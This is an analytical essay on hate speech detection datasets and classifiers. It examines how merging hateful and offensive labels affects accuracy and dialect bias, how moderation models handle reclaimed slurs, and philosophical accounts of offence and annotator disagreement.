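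Fortuna and colleagues also ran Perspective, a toxicity classifier built by Google and its sister company Jigsaw, on each class. It was best at identifying general toxicity and offence, less good at hate speech, and worse still at racism and threats. This fits the idea that a broad classifier mostly learns to detect rudeness. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the test sets had different base rates. A classifier that flags every tweet scores 0.90 on Davidson's tweets labelled "offensive" or "neither", but only 0.41 on those labelled "hateful" or "neither". Each test also compared one harmful class with harmless text, so none of them measured whether Perspective could tell hate from offence.

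Perspective's scores for "hate speech" also varied a lot between datasets, and Fortuna and colleagues concluded that each dataset has its own variety of hate speech. The base rates probably explain some of this too. Both 2020 studies describe older classifiers, so their scores don't show what current models can do, but training labels still influence those models.

### The same tweets after different training

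More recently, Dang and colleagues included Davidson's merged tweets among their sixteen test sets. BERT's macro-F1 on these tweets depended heavily on its training data.

| Training data for BERT | Macro-F1 on Davidson's merged tweets |
| --- | --- |
| Spanish datasets | 0.16 |
| German datasets | 0.29 |
| Seven datasets in English, German and Vietnamese | 0.49 |
| The same seven plus about 46,000 web texts labelled by a language model | 0.78 |
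| All seven English datasets, including Davidson's | 0.92 |
| All sixteen datasets, including Davidson's | 0.91 |

For comparison, labelling every tweet "hate" would score about 0.45, and labelling every tweet "neutral" about 0.14. BERT trained only on Spanish data must therefore have labelled nearly every tweet neutral, so its result reflects the language of its training data more than the labels.

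BERT scored 0.92 on Davidson's tweets after the all-English training but 0.49 after the mixed-language training, barely better than a program that labels everything "hate". On HateXplain, it scored 0.78 after either training, as one would expect if both included HateXplain. The scores indicate that Davidson's tweets were not among the seven datasets in the mixed-language set. The 0.92 therefore shows that BERT can learn this dataset's labels from its own examples, but it doesn't show a general ability to recognise hate, or even offence.

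The mixed set apparently included HateXplain, also with a merged "hate" class, so BERT had learned one merged label and still couldn't recognise another. The two classes have the same name and were built by the same rule but contain different kinds of text.

The web texts may have helped by supplying more examples of ordinary offensive language. The language model that labelled them put 31% of the English ones in an "offensive" class and another 34% in a "hate" class. Adding the texts raised the score on Davidson's tweets by 29 points. Of two other English datasets that seem to have been absent from the mixed set, one rose only from 0.59 to 0.60 and the other stayed at 0.52. Dang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the texts could have helped for other reasons, such as their style.

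Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at predicting the merged label. Qwen2.5-14B, a much larger language model than BERT, scored 0.85 on the merged tweets before fine-tuning and 0.75 after fine-tuning on the seven datasets. Those datasets include narrower tasks, such as detecting sexism or hate related to Covid, so the model may have learned a stricter definition of a positive. That would lower its score on Davidson's merged label, even if the model got better at finding actual hate.

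### A representative day on Twitter

All the datasets discussed so far overrepresent harmful text because researchers searched for it. *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses random samples of all the tweets posted on 21 September 2022, with 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and each of four English-speaking countries. Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral.

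Hateful tweets made up 0.7% of the total on average. Offensive tweets were more common everywhere, from 2.5 times as common as hateful ones in French to 19 times in Portuguese. If a detector identified the merged class perfectly, about 29% of the French tweets it flagged would therefore be hateful, but only 5% of the Portuguese ones. The ratio of offensive to hateful tweets in Davidson's data, about 13 to 1, is within the range found across languages, so the worked example is not unrealistically extreme.

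Tonneau and colleagues tested publicly available hate speech classifiers, Perspective's score for attacks on identity, and two language models. They measured average precision, which summarises a classifier's precision at different levels of recall. It averaged 87.2% on the short test cases from HateCheck and 40% on existing academic datasets, but only 9.4% on the representative tweets.

Some of that fall occurs because hate is rare, so even a small error rate on other tweets produces more false alarms than correct flags. If a classifier with the same error rates as Davidson's were given 10,000 tweets, of which 70 were hateful and 700 offensive, it would find about 43 of the hateful tweets and wrongly flag 35 offensive and 185 neutral ones, for a precision of 16%. In practice it would probably make fewer errors on neutral tweets, since the tweets in Davidson's "neither" class contain suspicious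 words. An average precision of 9.4% is poor but far better than the roughly 0.7% expected from a random ranking.

Confusing offensive tweets with hateful ones is another cause. Tonneau and colleagues examined the 50 tweets that the best classifier for each language and country scored as most hateful. On average, 32% were offensive but not hateful. In Arabic, English and Portuguese, and in the American and Kenyan samples, these offensive tweets outnumbered the hateful ones. Their share of the top 50 was larger where offence was more common relative to hate. Tonneau and colleagues attribute this to the swear words that offensive and hateful tweets share.

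Most of these systems were built or prompted to detect hate speech, and some may have learned from merged labels while others did not. The study therefore can't show how much of the confusion comes from merging. It does show that offensive tweets can still take many of the top places when a classifier is called a hate speech detector. Tonneau and colleagues also found that academic datasets concentrate on different target groups from those that people attack most on Twitter, which is another likely cause of the poor scores. Detection was better in languages and countries where the two matched more closely. Each sample also had few hateful tweets, between 31 and 430, and the classifiers date from 2024 or earlier.

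The results also matter for the plan to use a classifier for the first check and people for the second. To catch more than 80% of the hate, moderators would have to review at least 10% of all tweets. That would still save them up to 90% of the reading, but they would have to read about five million English tweets a day.

### Do language models confuse offence with hate?

The problem can remain even when a language model labels texts without any training on a hate speech dataset. Its labels still depend on a definition of "hate speech", and if the prompt doesn't supply one, the model may use a very broad one.

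In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) gave four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters all of Davidson's hateful and offensive tweets and asked, "Is this text hate speech?" The models had to answer yes or no while role-playing one of sixteen personality types. With most personalities, the answers from almost all the models frequently differed from more than 70% of the original labels.

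Only 7% of these tweets are hateful, so missed hate can account for at most 7 percentage points of the disagreement. At 70% disagreement, at least 63 points must come from offensive tweets that the model classified as hate, or about two thirds of all the offensive tweets. This calculation assumes that "no" was the correct answer for an offensive tweet, as it was in a survey of people that Yuan and colleagues ran on the same dataset. Results from another dataset support this assumption. There, Ministral-8B missed more of the posts that annotators in five countries had all called hateful than any other model did, so it evidently tended to answer "no". On Davidson's tweets, its answers matched the labels more often than the other models' answers did, which makes sense if "no" was usually right.

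The personalities also affected the answers. Qwen2.5-7B leaned towards "yes" on every tweet when playing one personality and was almost evenly divided when playing another, so the high error rates don't measure how the models behave in normal use. The prompt also didn't define hate speech. In the survey, 293 people answered the same question about ten hateful and ten offensive tweets, and those with five of the sixteen personality types called more than 60% of the tweets hate speech on average. A prompt like the one by Shen and colleagues, which states that offensive language doesn't count as hate, would better test whether a model can distinguish the two.

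*From Specialization to Generalization* more recently compared GPT5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with HIPPO, a 4-billion-parameter model that its developers fine-tuned on 36 datasets without merging their labels. The table gives their macro-F1 scores on three tasks.

| Task | GPT5-mini | HIPPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offensive or not (OLID's training data, with a later test set) | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Hateful, offensive or normal (HateXplain) | 0.41 | 0.70 |
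| Hateful, offensive or profane (HASOC) | 0.55 | 0.59 |

GPT5-mini was nearly as good as HIPPO at deciding whether a text was offensive, but far worse at separating hateful, offensive and normal posts. This is roughly the result to expect from a model that recognizes abusive language in general but is poor at predicting where a particular dataset draws the line between offence and hate. But the scores don't show which of the three classes it mixed up, and its prompt contained no definitions. On HASOC's three-way task the gap was small, mainly because HIPPO also did badly, which shows that even a model trained on separate labels can do poorly at this distinction.

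Another experiment suggests that training on separate labels also helps on a dataset left out of fine-tuning. HIPPO's base model scored 0.47 on HateXplain before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the other datasets alone raised the score to 0.60, and including HateXplain raised it to 0.70. So more than half of the improvement came from other researchers' labels, while the rest required examples of how HateXplain's annotators applied theirs.

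These comparisons use only small language models, and much stronger ones are now available. The results show that a language model doesn't automatically separate hate from offence, but they provide little evidence of how well the best current models would separate them if given a clear definition.

### Merged and separate training compared

If merging causes these errors, keeping the labels separate should reduce them. To test this, researchers could train the same model twice on the same texts, once with merged labels and once with separate ones, and compare how well the two versions detect hate. Published tests of this kind are hard to find.

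*An Explainable DistilBERT-BiLSTM-Attention Framework for Binary and Multi-Class Hate Speech Detection* has the closest comparison. It trains one model design on Davidson's tweets with two classes and with three, and gets an F1 of 0.968 and 0.970 respectively. The extra class apparently didn't lower the overall score, which weakens the argument that merging is needed to get good results on this dataset. But the two scores are for different tasks, and neither is a score for hate alone. A three-class classifier that labelled every hateful tweet offensive and got all the others right would still have an F1 of 0.91, averaged by class size.

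A fair comparison would score classifiers trained on merged and separate labels on the hateful texts alone, and report results for those without swear words separately. Keeping the labels separate would probably help most by reducing false alarms on vulgar tweets, because the classifier would train on thousands of examples of swearing that isn't hate. It might help much less with politely worded hate, since a classifier can't learn to recognise texts that the keyword search never collected or that the annotators labelled as harmless.

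## Whose speech is misjudged when offensive wording counts as hate?

False alarms on vulgar text affect some people more than others, because words that outsiders find offensive can be ordinary or affectionate within a community. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, give an example from African American English (AAE), a dialect used by many, but not all, African Americans and by some other people. When they tested the toxicity classifier Perspective, "I saw him yesterday" scored 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 95%, although the two sentences mean the same thing and AAE speakers understand them as equally harmless.

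The error builds up in stages. Keyword searches for slurs and swear words bring in many tweets in African American English (AAE), because AAE speakers use some of these words in everyday conversation. Annotators then read each tweet without knowing who wrote it or to whom, and label many of these tweets offensive. A classifier trained on the labels learns to treat the dialect's words as evidence of offence and flags other tweets that contain them. If the researchers merged the offensive and hateful labels under the name "hate", the classifier marks all of these tweets as hate.

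### African American English in the training data

Sap and colleagues measured this in the Davidson and Founta datasets. They estimated the probability that each tweet was in AAE, using a model that other researchers had built from US census data and about 60 million tweets with known locations. The table shows how this probability correlates with the labels. A correlation of 0 means there is no linear relationship, and 1 means there is a perfect one.

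| Dataset | Hateful | Offensive or abusive | The two merged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson | −0.06 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Founta | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

The last column is derived from the paper's figures and does not appear in the paper. In Davidson's data, the merged class is everything outside the "neither" class. The "neither" class has a correlation of −0.41 with AAE, so the merged class has a correlation of 0.41. For Founta's data, one can combine the two correlations using the class sizes.

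In Davidson's data, the hate label is almost unrelated to dialect, but a merged label called "hate" would be clearly associated with AAE. In Founta's data, the hate label already has a weak association with AAE, mostly because of the n-word spelled with a final "-a", which African Americans often use innocuously. When Sap and colleagues left out tweets containing that spelling, the correlation fell to 0.05. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) found two topics that were especially common among Founta's abusive tweets and strongly linked one of them to AAE.

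Sap and colleagues also trained a neural network on each dataset and tested it on tweets not used in training. The next table shows how often the network gave tweets a label that annotators had not given them. "White-aligned" tweets use language typical of white Americans.

| Training data and label | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson, offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson, hateful | 0.8% | 3.8% |
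| Founta, abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta, hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The classifier trained on Davidson's data was more accurate on AAE tweets (94%) than on white-aligned ones (88%), so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Annotators had labelled nearly all the AAE tweets offensive, so a classifier that almost always predicts "offensive" will usually match their labels. The classifier got 5.7% of the AAE tweets wrong. If those errors included 46.3% of the AAE tweets without the offensive label, such tweets made up at most 12% of the AAE tweets, and at least 88% had the label.

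With separate labels, this classifier was less likely to mislabel AAE tweets as hateful than white-aligned tweets. Merging the labels would remove that protection. However, the 46.3% somewhat overstates the errors a merged classifier would make, because it includes hateful tweets that the network called offensive, which would be correct under a merged label.

The bias carried over to ordinary tweets. In a collection of 56 million tweets, the network trained on Davidson's data gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, against 18.5% for white-aligned ones. The probabilities of hate were about 3.2% and 2.2%. Merging the two labels would therefore widen the gap from one percentage point on hate to 21 points on the merged label. A second collection came from 4,132 people who had reported their race in a survey, so it didn't have to be inferred from their language. The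 probability of being offensive was 20.0% for African Americans' tweets and 13.5% for white people's. The smaller gap makes sense, since many African Americans don't tweet in AAE.

These comparisons assume that AAE tweets are no more toxic on average than other tweets. Sap and colleagues state this assumption but didn't test it. If AAE tweets did contain more real insults, part of the gap would not be an error. But at least some of the gap probably is an error, because annotators in a separate experiment called AAE tweets offensive less often when told the tweets' likely dialect.

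### A comparison of five datasets

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, looked for the same bias in five Twitter datasets. They trained a logistic regression classifier on each one and ran it on tweets by users who, according to the same dialect model, mostly wrote in "black-aligned" or "white-aligned" language. They drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each group and averaged the results. In almost every comparison, the classifiers put black-aligned tweets in a harmful class more often than white-aligned tweets.

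Two of the datasets have separate classes for hateful and for offensive or abusive tweets. For these, adding the rates for the two classes gives roughly the rate for a merged label, assuming that a classifier trained on merged labels would flag the same tweets.

| Training data and predicted label | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson, hateful | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
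| Davidson, offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Davidson, either | 22.2% | 8.4% | 2.6 |
| Founta, hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta, abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| Founta, either | 28.9% | 14.1% | 2.0 |

Merging the labels hardly changes the ratios between the rates at which black-aligned and white-aligned tweets are called hateful, so the bias exists either way, but merging makes it affect more people. With Davidson's labels kept separate, about 49 of every 1,000 black-aligned tweets are called hateful, 30 more than for white-aligned tweets. With merged labels, the number rises to 222, which is 138 more than for white-aligned tweets. Most of these are probably false alarms, because hateful and offensive tweets are rare in random samples.

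The results partly conflict with those of Sap and colleagues, whose network was less likely to wrongly label AAE tweets as hateful when tested on Davidson's own tweets. Those tweets all contained terms from a hate speech lexicon, whereas the results here come from ordinary tweets, and the classifiers differ too. On ordinary tweets, Sap and colleagues also found slightly higher probabilities of hate for AAE.

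The groups might use different words, so Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber repeated the experiment using only tweets that contained a particular word. For the "-a" spelling of the n-word, the classifier trained on Davidson's data labeled 58% of black-aligned tweets and 65% of white-aligned tweets hateful. The white-aligned rate should be higher, since the word is more likely to be an insult when a white person uses it. The classifier labeled nearly all the remaining tweets offensive, so a merged label would flag about 99% of the tweets in both groups and the difference would disappear. The researchers expect that without the offensive class, the classifier would have labeled many of these tweets hate speech.

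The tweets had no abuse labels and no reliable record of the users' race, so some of the disparity could reflect real differences. The dialect model may also rely on some of the same words as the classifiers. But among tweets containing the same word, the disparity usually persisted, although it was generally smaller.

One of the five datasets has only two classes, harassment and everything else, and its classifier flagged black-aligned tweets just 1.4 times as often as white-aligned ones. This doesn't show that merging is harmless, because the dataset's harassment class is narrower than a merged class would be. The researchers who built the dataset had tried to separate serious harassment from merely offensive content before reducing their categories to two. The classifier also found only 19% of the harassment in its own test data.

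### Reclaimed slurs and mock insults

A community reclaims a slur when its members start using the word among themselves to express pride or friendship. Insults without slurs can also be friendly. Drag queens, for example, trade cutting remarks in a practice called "reading". *The use of ‘reading’ as an interactional practice of mock impoliteness* describes how insiders value these remarks as a way of "building a thick skin" for a hostile world, although an outsider could mistake them for real rudeness.

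Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*, used Perspective to score tweets by prominent American drag queens and by white nationalists. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts got higher toxicity scores than the white nationalists' accounts. When the researchers read the tweets, they found that Perspective had not accounted for the different meaning that some conventionally offensive words have in LGBTQ speech.

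Perspective's toxicity score is meant to measure rudeness, and a white nationalist who writes politely may well be less rude than a drag queen insulting a friend, so the result is less absurd than it sounds. But a platform that uses the score to find hate will remove the drag queen's joke and leave up the white nationalist's racism. Prominent drag queens are also not typical of LGBTQ users, and they may use mock insults unusually often in public. However, research at the University of Southern California, described in USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024), found that classifiers also tend to misjudge non-binary users' tweets as toxic.

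A classifier given only the text can't solve this problem completely, because the right answer may depend on who wrote it. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) handles this by having annotators judge each post containing a slur twice, once assuming the author belongs to the group the slur targets and once assuming they don't.

In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to 300 posts, 100 for each of three words: the n-word, an anti-gay slur and "bitch". Members of the group each word targets said whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech. The researchers then compared the share who said yes with Perspective's score for attacks on identity. A smaller average gap means the score matches the annotators' wishes better.

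| Word | Gap if the author is an insider | Gap if the author is an outsider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Anti-gay slur | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "Bitch" | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Perspective's scores for posts containing the n-word fit far better if one assumes that outsiders wrote them all, and none of these posts scored below 0.40. Scores for the other two words show no such pattern, so the overall conclusion that Perspective scores posts as if outsiders wrote them rests mostly on the n-word. The study had only six annotators for each slur and nine for "bitch", recruited through AI research networks.

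### Do newer systems make the same mistake?

Perspective is being phased out, and platforms are turning to language models for moderation. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight such systems on the same 300 posts. Four were general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, and four were built for moderation. They either asked the system whether each post used the slur in a reclaimed or a derogatory way, or inferred this from whether the system flagged the post. They then compared the answers with the annotators' majority vote.

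Agreement between the models and the annotators, measured with Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three words, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On the n-word, only Llama 3 did better than chance, with a kappa of 0.04. The annotators judged about 59% of the posts to be reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system did better than that, and only when the prompt defined both reclaimed and derogatory use. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one.

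The low agreement is partly due to the gold labels. Annotators agreed no better than chance on whether a use of the n-word was reclaimed, even when all types of reclamation were counted as one. A majority vote among people who agree so little is close to random, so no model could reliably predict it. The n-word result therefore doesn't show that the models are worse at understanding Black users' language, although Chance and Chang treat it as a sign that they are. WildGuard's result is stronger evidence of over-flagging, because a system that flags everything is useless whichever labels are right. However, its developers designed it to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts.

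Changing the instructions helped some models. ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, judges a text against a written policy. Adding a sentence saying that reclaimed language doesn't violate the policy raised its F1 at finding reclaimed uses from 0.45 to 0.64, still below the 0.74 a program would get by always answering "reclaimed". The added sentence lowered the average violation score by 0.13 for reclaimed posts but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so some of the improvement came from lower scores in general. For Llama 3 and another general-purpose model, adding definitions made the answers worse.

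All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and stronger ones might do better. The test also covers slurs rather than dialect. Newer models do seem to handle AAE worse in other tasks. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested reward models, which score answers during the training of language models, and found them 4% less accurate on average at predicting human preferences for texts in AAE. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six language models with 14 to 70 billion parameters and found that they were more likely to continue AAE text in standard American English than in AAE. These results make a dialect gap in hate detection plausible, but neither study measured it.

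One way to avoid mislabelling harmless speech is to require more evidence than the words alone. Hou (2024), in *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, relabelled 400 of Davidson's tweets under a rule that a tweet is toxic only if it is both aggressive and directed at other people. An AAE tweet joking about someone's devotion to a boyfriend contains two words that count as aggressive, but it isn't toxic because it attacks nobody. Affectionate insults remain difficult because they do address someone, so the annotator still has to decide whether they are attacks.

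### Sexist words as merely offensive

The opposite error is to put hateful text in the offensive class. Davidson and colleagues noticed in 2017 that their annotators tended to label racist and homophobic slurs as hateful, but words that demean women as merely offensive. The annotators seem to have brought this distinction with them. It wasn't in their guidelines, which defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group or is meant to insult or humiliate its members, and so covered women as well as any other group.

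This observation comes from reading tweets, and the paper gives no count of the sexist tweets in each class. The 2019 experiment by Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber gives a rough idea of the effect. The classifier labeled 58% to 65% of tweets with the "-a" spelling of the n-word hateful. It labeled less than 2% of tweets containing "bitch" hateful and almost all the rest of them offensive. Most uses of "bitch" aren't attacks on women, so a low figure is reasonable. But many uses of the n-word in that spelling are friendly, so it is hard to justify such a large difference by what people mean by the two words.

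Separate labels are therefore fair only insofar as annotators apply them correctly. In Davidson's data, annotators labeled some casual AAE as hateful and some contempt for women as only offensive. They also missed racism that didn't look like abuse to them. For example, they labeled a tweet saying that white people needed weapons against "subhuman trash" as neither hateful nor offensive, but the classifier correctly flagged it.

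Choosing annotators who care about sexism doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Feminist and anti-racist activists labelled one of the five datasets in the 2019 comparison, and the classifier trained on it classified black-aligned tweets as sexist twice as often as white-aligned ones. Another classifier, trained on an earlier dataset with a sexism class, classified about 95% of tweets containing "bitch" as sexist. At that rate, it would flag misogynistic uses of the word, but also most tweets in which women use it affectionately to their friends. Most of the sexist tweets in that earlier dataset were about an Australian television show, and two users wrote 70% of them, so the classifier was trained on a very narrow range of sexism.

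### Would merging catch more sexism?

A defender of merging can reply that it makes this second error harmless, because a sexist tweet is in the positive class whether or not the annotator took the sexism seriously enough to call it hate. This is an advantage for a platform that treats all abuse the same. With Davidson's separate labels, a platform that removed only hate would leave up most of the sexist abuse.

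The advantage is smaller in practice than it looks. Merging helps only with sexist text that annotators found at least offensive, so a polite claim that women are unfit to lead may still fall into the "neither" class. A classifier may also miss sexist text that the positive class includes. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko trained a classifier on a broad toxicity label, and it missed most sexist tweets.

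Merging the labels harms people whose speech is already wrongly labelled offensive. At the rates in the table above, a platform that switched from Davidson's hate label to the merged one would flag another 173 of every 1,000 black-aligned tweets and another 65 of every 1,000 white-aligned ones. Some of these would be sexist abuse, but many would be swearing, rap lyrics and jokes between friends. Black women would probably be among those wrongly flagged, so merging can silence some of the people it is supposed to protect. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser, 2020) cites a comparable case in which Black activists reported that Facebook had deleted their posts about experiencing racism.

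Merging also hides the mistake it is meant to correct. Because the labels were separate, Davidson and colleagues could see that their annotators were more lenient towards sexism. Had they collected only a merged label, the bias would still have influenced which tweets counted as positive, but nobody could have found it by comparing the classes. With separate labels, researchers can reread the offensive class for attacks on women and move those tweets to the hateful class. For Davidson's dataset that means rereading most of the tweets, which is a lot of work but less than labelling all of them again.

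## Is offence only an individual reaction?

Checking a dataset's offensive class for errors makes sense only if annotators can be wrong about what is offensive. Cercas Curry and colleagues hold that offence is a subjective experience and that only the annotator can know how offended they are. On that view, an annotator who labels a joke between friends offensive has reported a real reaction, so there is no mistake to correct.

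They use "subjective" in a strong sense. Drawing on philosophy, they take it to imply that all valid knowledge of a matter comes from personal experience, so there are no communal truths about it. (They don't think racism and sexism are subjective in this sense, because they hold that a culture defines them.) Their argument about offence has roughly four steps:

1. To be offended is to have a feeling, namely moral outrage or disgust.
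2. People have this feeling more strongly about things that matter to them, so the same text affects them differently.
3. Only the person who has the feeling can know how strong it is.
4. Offensiveness is therefore a matter of individual reaction, and no shared standard can show that an annotator is wrong.

The first three steps closely follow what Cercas Curry and colleagues write, and the fourth spells out what their definition of "subjective" implies for annotation. The argument explains why annotators disagree so often. But its conclusion follows from the other steps only if we also assume that a text's offensiveness is only the offence its readers take.

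### Is offensiveness just the offence people take?

Cercas Curry and colleagues cite the philosopher Andrew Sneddon for the idea that offence is outrage or disgust. In *Offense and Offensiveness* (2020), Sneddon describes offence more broadly, as a "moralized bad feeling". He treats offensiveness as a separate topic and explains it by symbolic value, meaning what words, objects and acts stand for.

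Cercas Curry and colleagues point out that burning the American flag is more likely to offend an American than a European. This is true of the feeling of offence, but a European who feels none can still see that burning a country's flag insults that country, because the act has a public meaning. In a later article, Sneddon makes a similar point about *Piss Christ*, a photograph of a crucifix in the artist's urine. Urinating on something is a conventional way of showing disrespect, so even a non-Christian can understand why the picture offended Christians.

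Sneddon also doubts the assumption on which the argument depends. Canada's broadcasting code requires warnings for material that is "susceptible of offending viewers", which Sneddon reads as defining the offensive as whatever people tend to be offended by. Sneddon allows that this may be partly right but calls it deeply problematic. One problem is that the definition makes a mixed-race couple's hand-holding offensive if it outrages their town, and makes a slur inoffensive if its targets have heard it so often that they no longer react.

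Cercas Curry and colleagues also cite Sneddon's view that people give claims of offensiveness more credence than they deserve. This fits awkwardly with the paper's conclusion, because if "that's offensive" only reported the speaker's feeling, an honest speaker should always be believed. Sneddon's view makes more sense if such claims are partly about the text and can be wrong, although Sneddon may also mean that people give them too much moral weight.

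### Can someone be offended by mistake?

Offence, unlike pain, can apparently be mistaken. In *Toward a Theory of Offense*, Liu (2021) argues that a person feels offended by someone's act only if the person endorses some norm and judges that the act violates it. The norm can concern morality, politics, etiquette or taste. One of Liu's examples is a coffee lover offended that someone else takes too much milk and sugar.

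A sincere feeling of offence can rest on a false judgement. Liu imagines someone kindly offering a Chinese friend a lift by asking, "Do you have a car?" The friend takes this to mean that Chinese people are too poor to own cars, and is offended. Once the friend understands the question, there is no longer a reason to be offended. Annotators can make the same kind of mistake. In Davidson's study, for instance, those who labelled a complaint about a football team's racist name as hateful may have been sincerely offended by something the writer didn't say. A second reading would correct the label without anyone having to dispute how the annotators felt.

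Liu's theory also explains how people can take offence on behalf of others. Men can be offended by contempt for women, and people who aren't Jewish can be offended by antisemitism. These cases are hard to explain if, as Cercas Curry and colleagues say, an offended person takes what offends them as a personal affront. In Liu's account, these people see one of their norms under attack, even though nobody has attacked them.

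Offence still depends on the person, because people endorse different norms. Liu accepts that a white supremacist who is offended by racial justice may have correctly judged that it violates a racist norm. Two annotators can therefore understand a text equally well and still disagree about whether it offends them. But under the theory, offence is more than a bare sensation. One can ask which norm the annotator had in mind and whether the text violates it, and the second question often has a right answer.

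Liu's theory doesn't cover one sense of "offended". English speakers say that a bad smell offends them, meaning only that it is unpleasant. According to Liu, the corresponding Chinese and German words lack this sense. Some English-speaking annotators may call swearing "offensive" in this sense when they dislike it but don't consider it wrong. Their answers would then be closer to reports of a sensation, and annotators working in other languages might answer a translated question differently.

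It seems largely right that only the offended person knows how strong the feeling is. If so, nobody else can correct an annotator's rating of their own offence, but differences between ratings are also harder to interpret. If one annotator rates a comment 3 out of 5 and another rates it 4, the second may be more offended or may just use higher numbers, and nobody can compare the two feelings directly.

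### Offensive to whom?

Another objection to the label "offensive" is that it is incomplete without a specified audience, since a text that offends one group of readers may not bother another. Online audiences are so mixed that an annotator who tries to imagine how "people" will react is bound to misjudge some of them. City-TV, a Canadian broadcaster, warns that a programme "may be offensive to some viewers". Sneddon observes that, taken literally, this warning makes offensiveness relative to the audience. The warning is also true of almost any programme, so viewers learn very little from it.

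This is a good objection to guidelines that define offensive text by its effect on unspecified readers, but it doesn't support the view that offence is purely individual. "This picture offends many devout Christians" is a claim about an audience, and an atheist can find out whether it is true by asking some Christians. Answering the objection requires a named audience, and perhaps a survey of it.

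Even a dataset that doesn't name an audience has one. If the gold label is the majority vote of three crowd workers, the audience is in effect whoever signed up for the work. How much this matters depends on how much people's reactions vary and whether they differ between groups.

### How much do readers disagree?

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced a dataset called POPQUORN to study this. For its offensiveness task, 262 people, recruited to match the US population in sex, age and race, each rated how offensive they found 50 Reddit comments, from 1 to 5. The 1,500 comments received an average of 8.7 ratings each. Pei and Jurgens chose many borderline comments, where they expected a rater's background to matter most.

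Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.29. If one treats the ratings as ordinary numbers, this means differences between the comments account for about 29% of the variation in individual ratings. The rest comes from differences between raters and from chance, such as lapses of attention.

Yet the average ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with scores that other people gave the same comments in an earlier study. Those raters used a different method, picking the most and the least offensive comment from a small set. If offence were purely individual, the averages of two separate groups should not match. Individuals can agree poorly and still produce a fairly stable average, because their differences partly cancel out. With an alpha of 0.29, the averages of two groups of nine raters should have a correlation of about 0.79.

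In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues ran a much larger survey, in which 17,280 Americans rated the toxicity of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each comment, and all five gave the same answer for only 15% of the comments.

That result depends on a strict test of agreement. Raters chose from five answers, from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic", and they counted as disagreeing even if four chose "not at all" and one chose "slightly". The team had also used a pilot to find which comments people disagreed about, and then included more of them. In the pilot, agreement was 90% on comments that the classifier Perspective scored lowest for toxicity, about 65% on some with mid-range scores, and 80% on those it scored highest. People mostly agree about clear cases, which is hard to explain if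 each reaction depends only on the reader.

Some disagreement also arises because people understand the word "offensive" differently. Before the main survey, Kumar and colleagues asked different groups what they look for when deciding whether a post is "offensive", "hateful" or "toxic". Of the 72 people asked about "offensive", 42% to 44% mentioned insulting or demeaning content, about a third mentioned attacks on identity or hate speech, and 21% mentioned profanity. Two people who feel the same about a swear word could therefore give different answers, and a definition could remove this kind of disagreement. The main survey used "toxic", which people understood most broadly, so its results are only indirect evidence about offence.

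### Do group differences explain the variation?

The evidence suggests that group differences explain only a small part of the variation in offence ratings, so choosing a balanced set of annotators would not capture most of it. In POPQUORN, compared with white raters, Black raters scored the same comments 0.29 points higher on average and Hispanic raters scored them 0.30 points lower. Compared with the youngest group, people aged 60 to 64 gave ratings 0.31 points higher and those aged 25 to 29 gave ratings 0.19 points lower. Non-binary raters scored comments 0.24 points lower than men. Pei and Jurgens found no significant difference between men and women or between levels of education.

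These differences are small next to the variation between individuals. The standard errors that Pei and Jurgens report imply that ratings of the same comment have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. In a sample that was half Black and half white, a gap of 0.29 points would explain less than 2% of the variation between ratings of the same comment. Even the gap of 0.59 points between Black and Hispanic raters would explain only about 7% in an equally divided sample. In the actual sample, the demographic traits together probably explain a few per cent.

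The differences are also less certain than they look. The statistical model accounts for how offensive each comment is but not for how harsh each rater generally is, so it treats one person's 50 ratings as independent evidence about that person's group. If a tenth of the variation between ratings of the same comment came from raters' general harshness, the standard errors should be about 2.4 times as large. The difference between Black and Asian raters, for example, would then no longer be statistically significant.

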